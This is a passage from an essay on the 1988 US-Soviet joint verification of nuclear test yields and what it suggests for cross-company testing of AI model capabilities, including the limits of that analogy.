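The dispute eased after each country let the other measure one of its explosions. In August 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada, and in September American scientists went to Kazakhstan. The visitors placed a cable in the ground near the bomb and recorded how quickly the shock wave crushed it. This measured the yield more directly, and they could compare the result with the seismic readings from the same explosion. The cable method was accurate to within a factor of about 1.3, so a test at the limit would read above 200 kilotons less than 2% of the time.

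A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements at tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The two governments thus settled the argument by improving the measurement together, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. The limit had survived years of poor measurement partly because a high reading led to consultations rather than an automatic penalty.

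AI companies could copy part of this by separately testing the same model, each with its usual methods, and comparing the results. That would show how much their measurements differ, but not which is right. An explosion has a definite yield, which the cable came close to measuring, but no instrument measures a model's full capability, so every company might underestimate it in the same way.

The superpowers could also measure each other's explosions without permission, because seismic waves cross borders, but a developer can keep an unreleased model entirely out of sight. During the treaty's disputed years, a rival took the measurements and had reason to suspect the worst, whereas an AI developer usually tests its own models and would like a low result.

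The calibration in Kazakhstan stayed useful because the rock didn't change. An evaluation calibrated on one AI model may be unreliable for its successor a few months later, so the companies would have to keep repeating the calibration.
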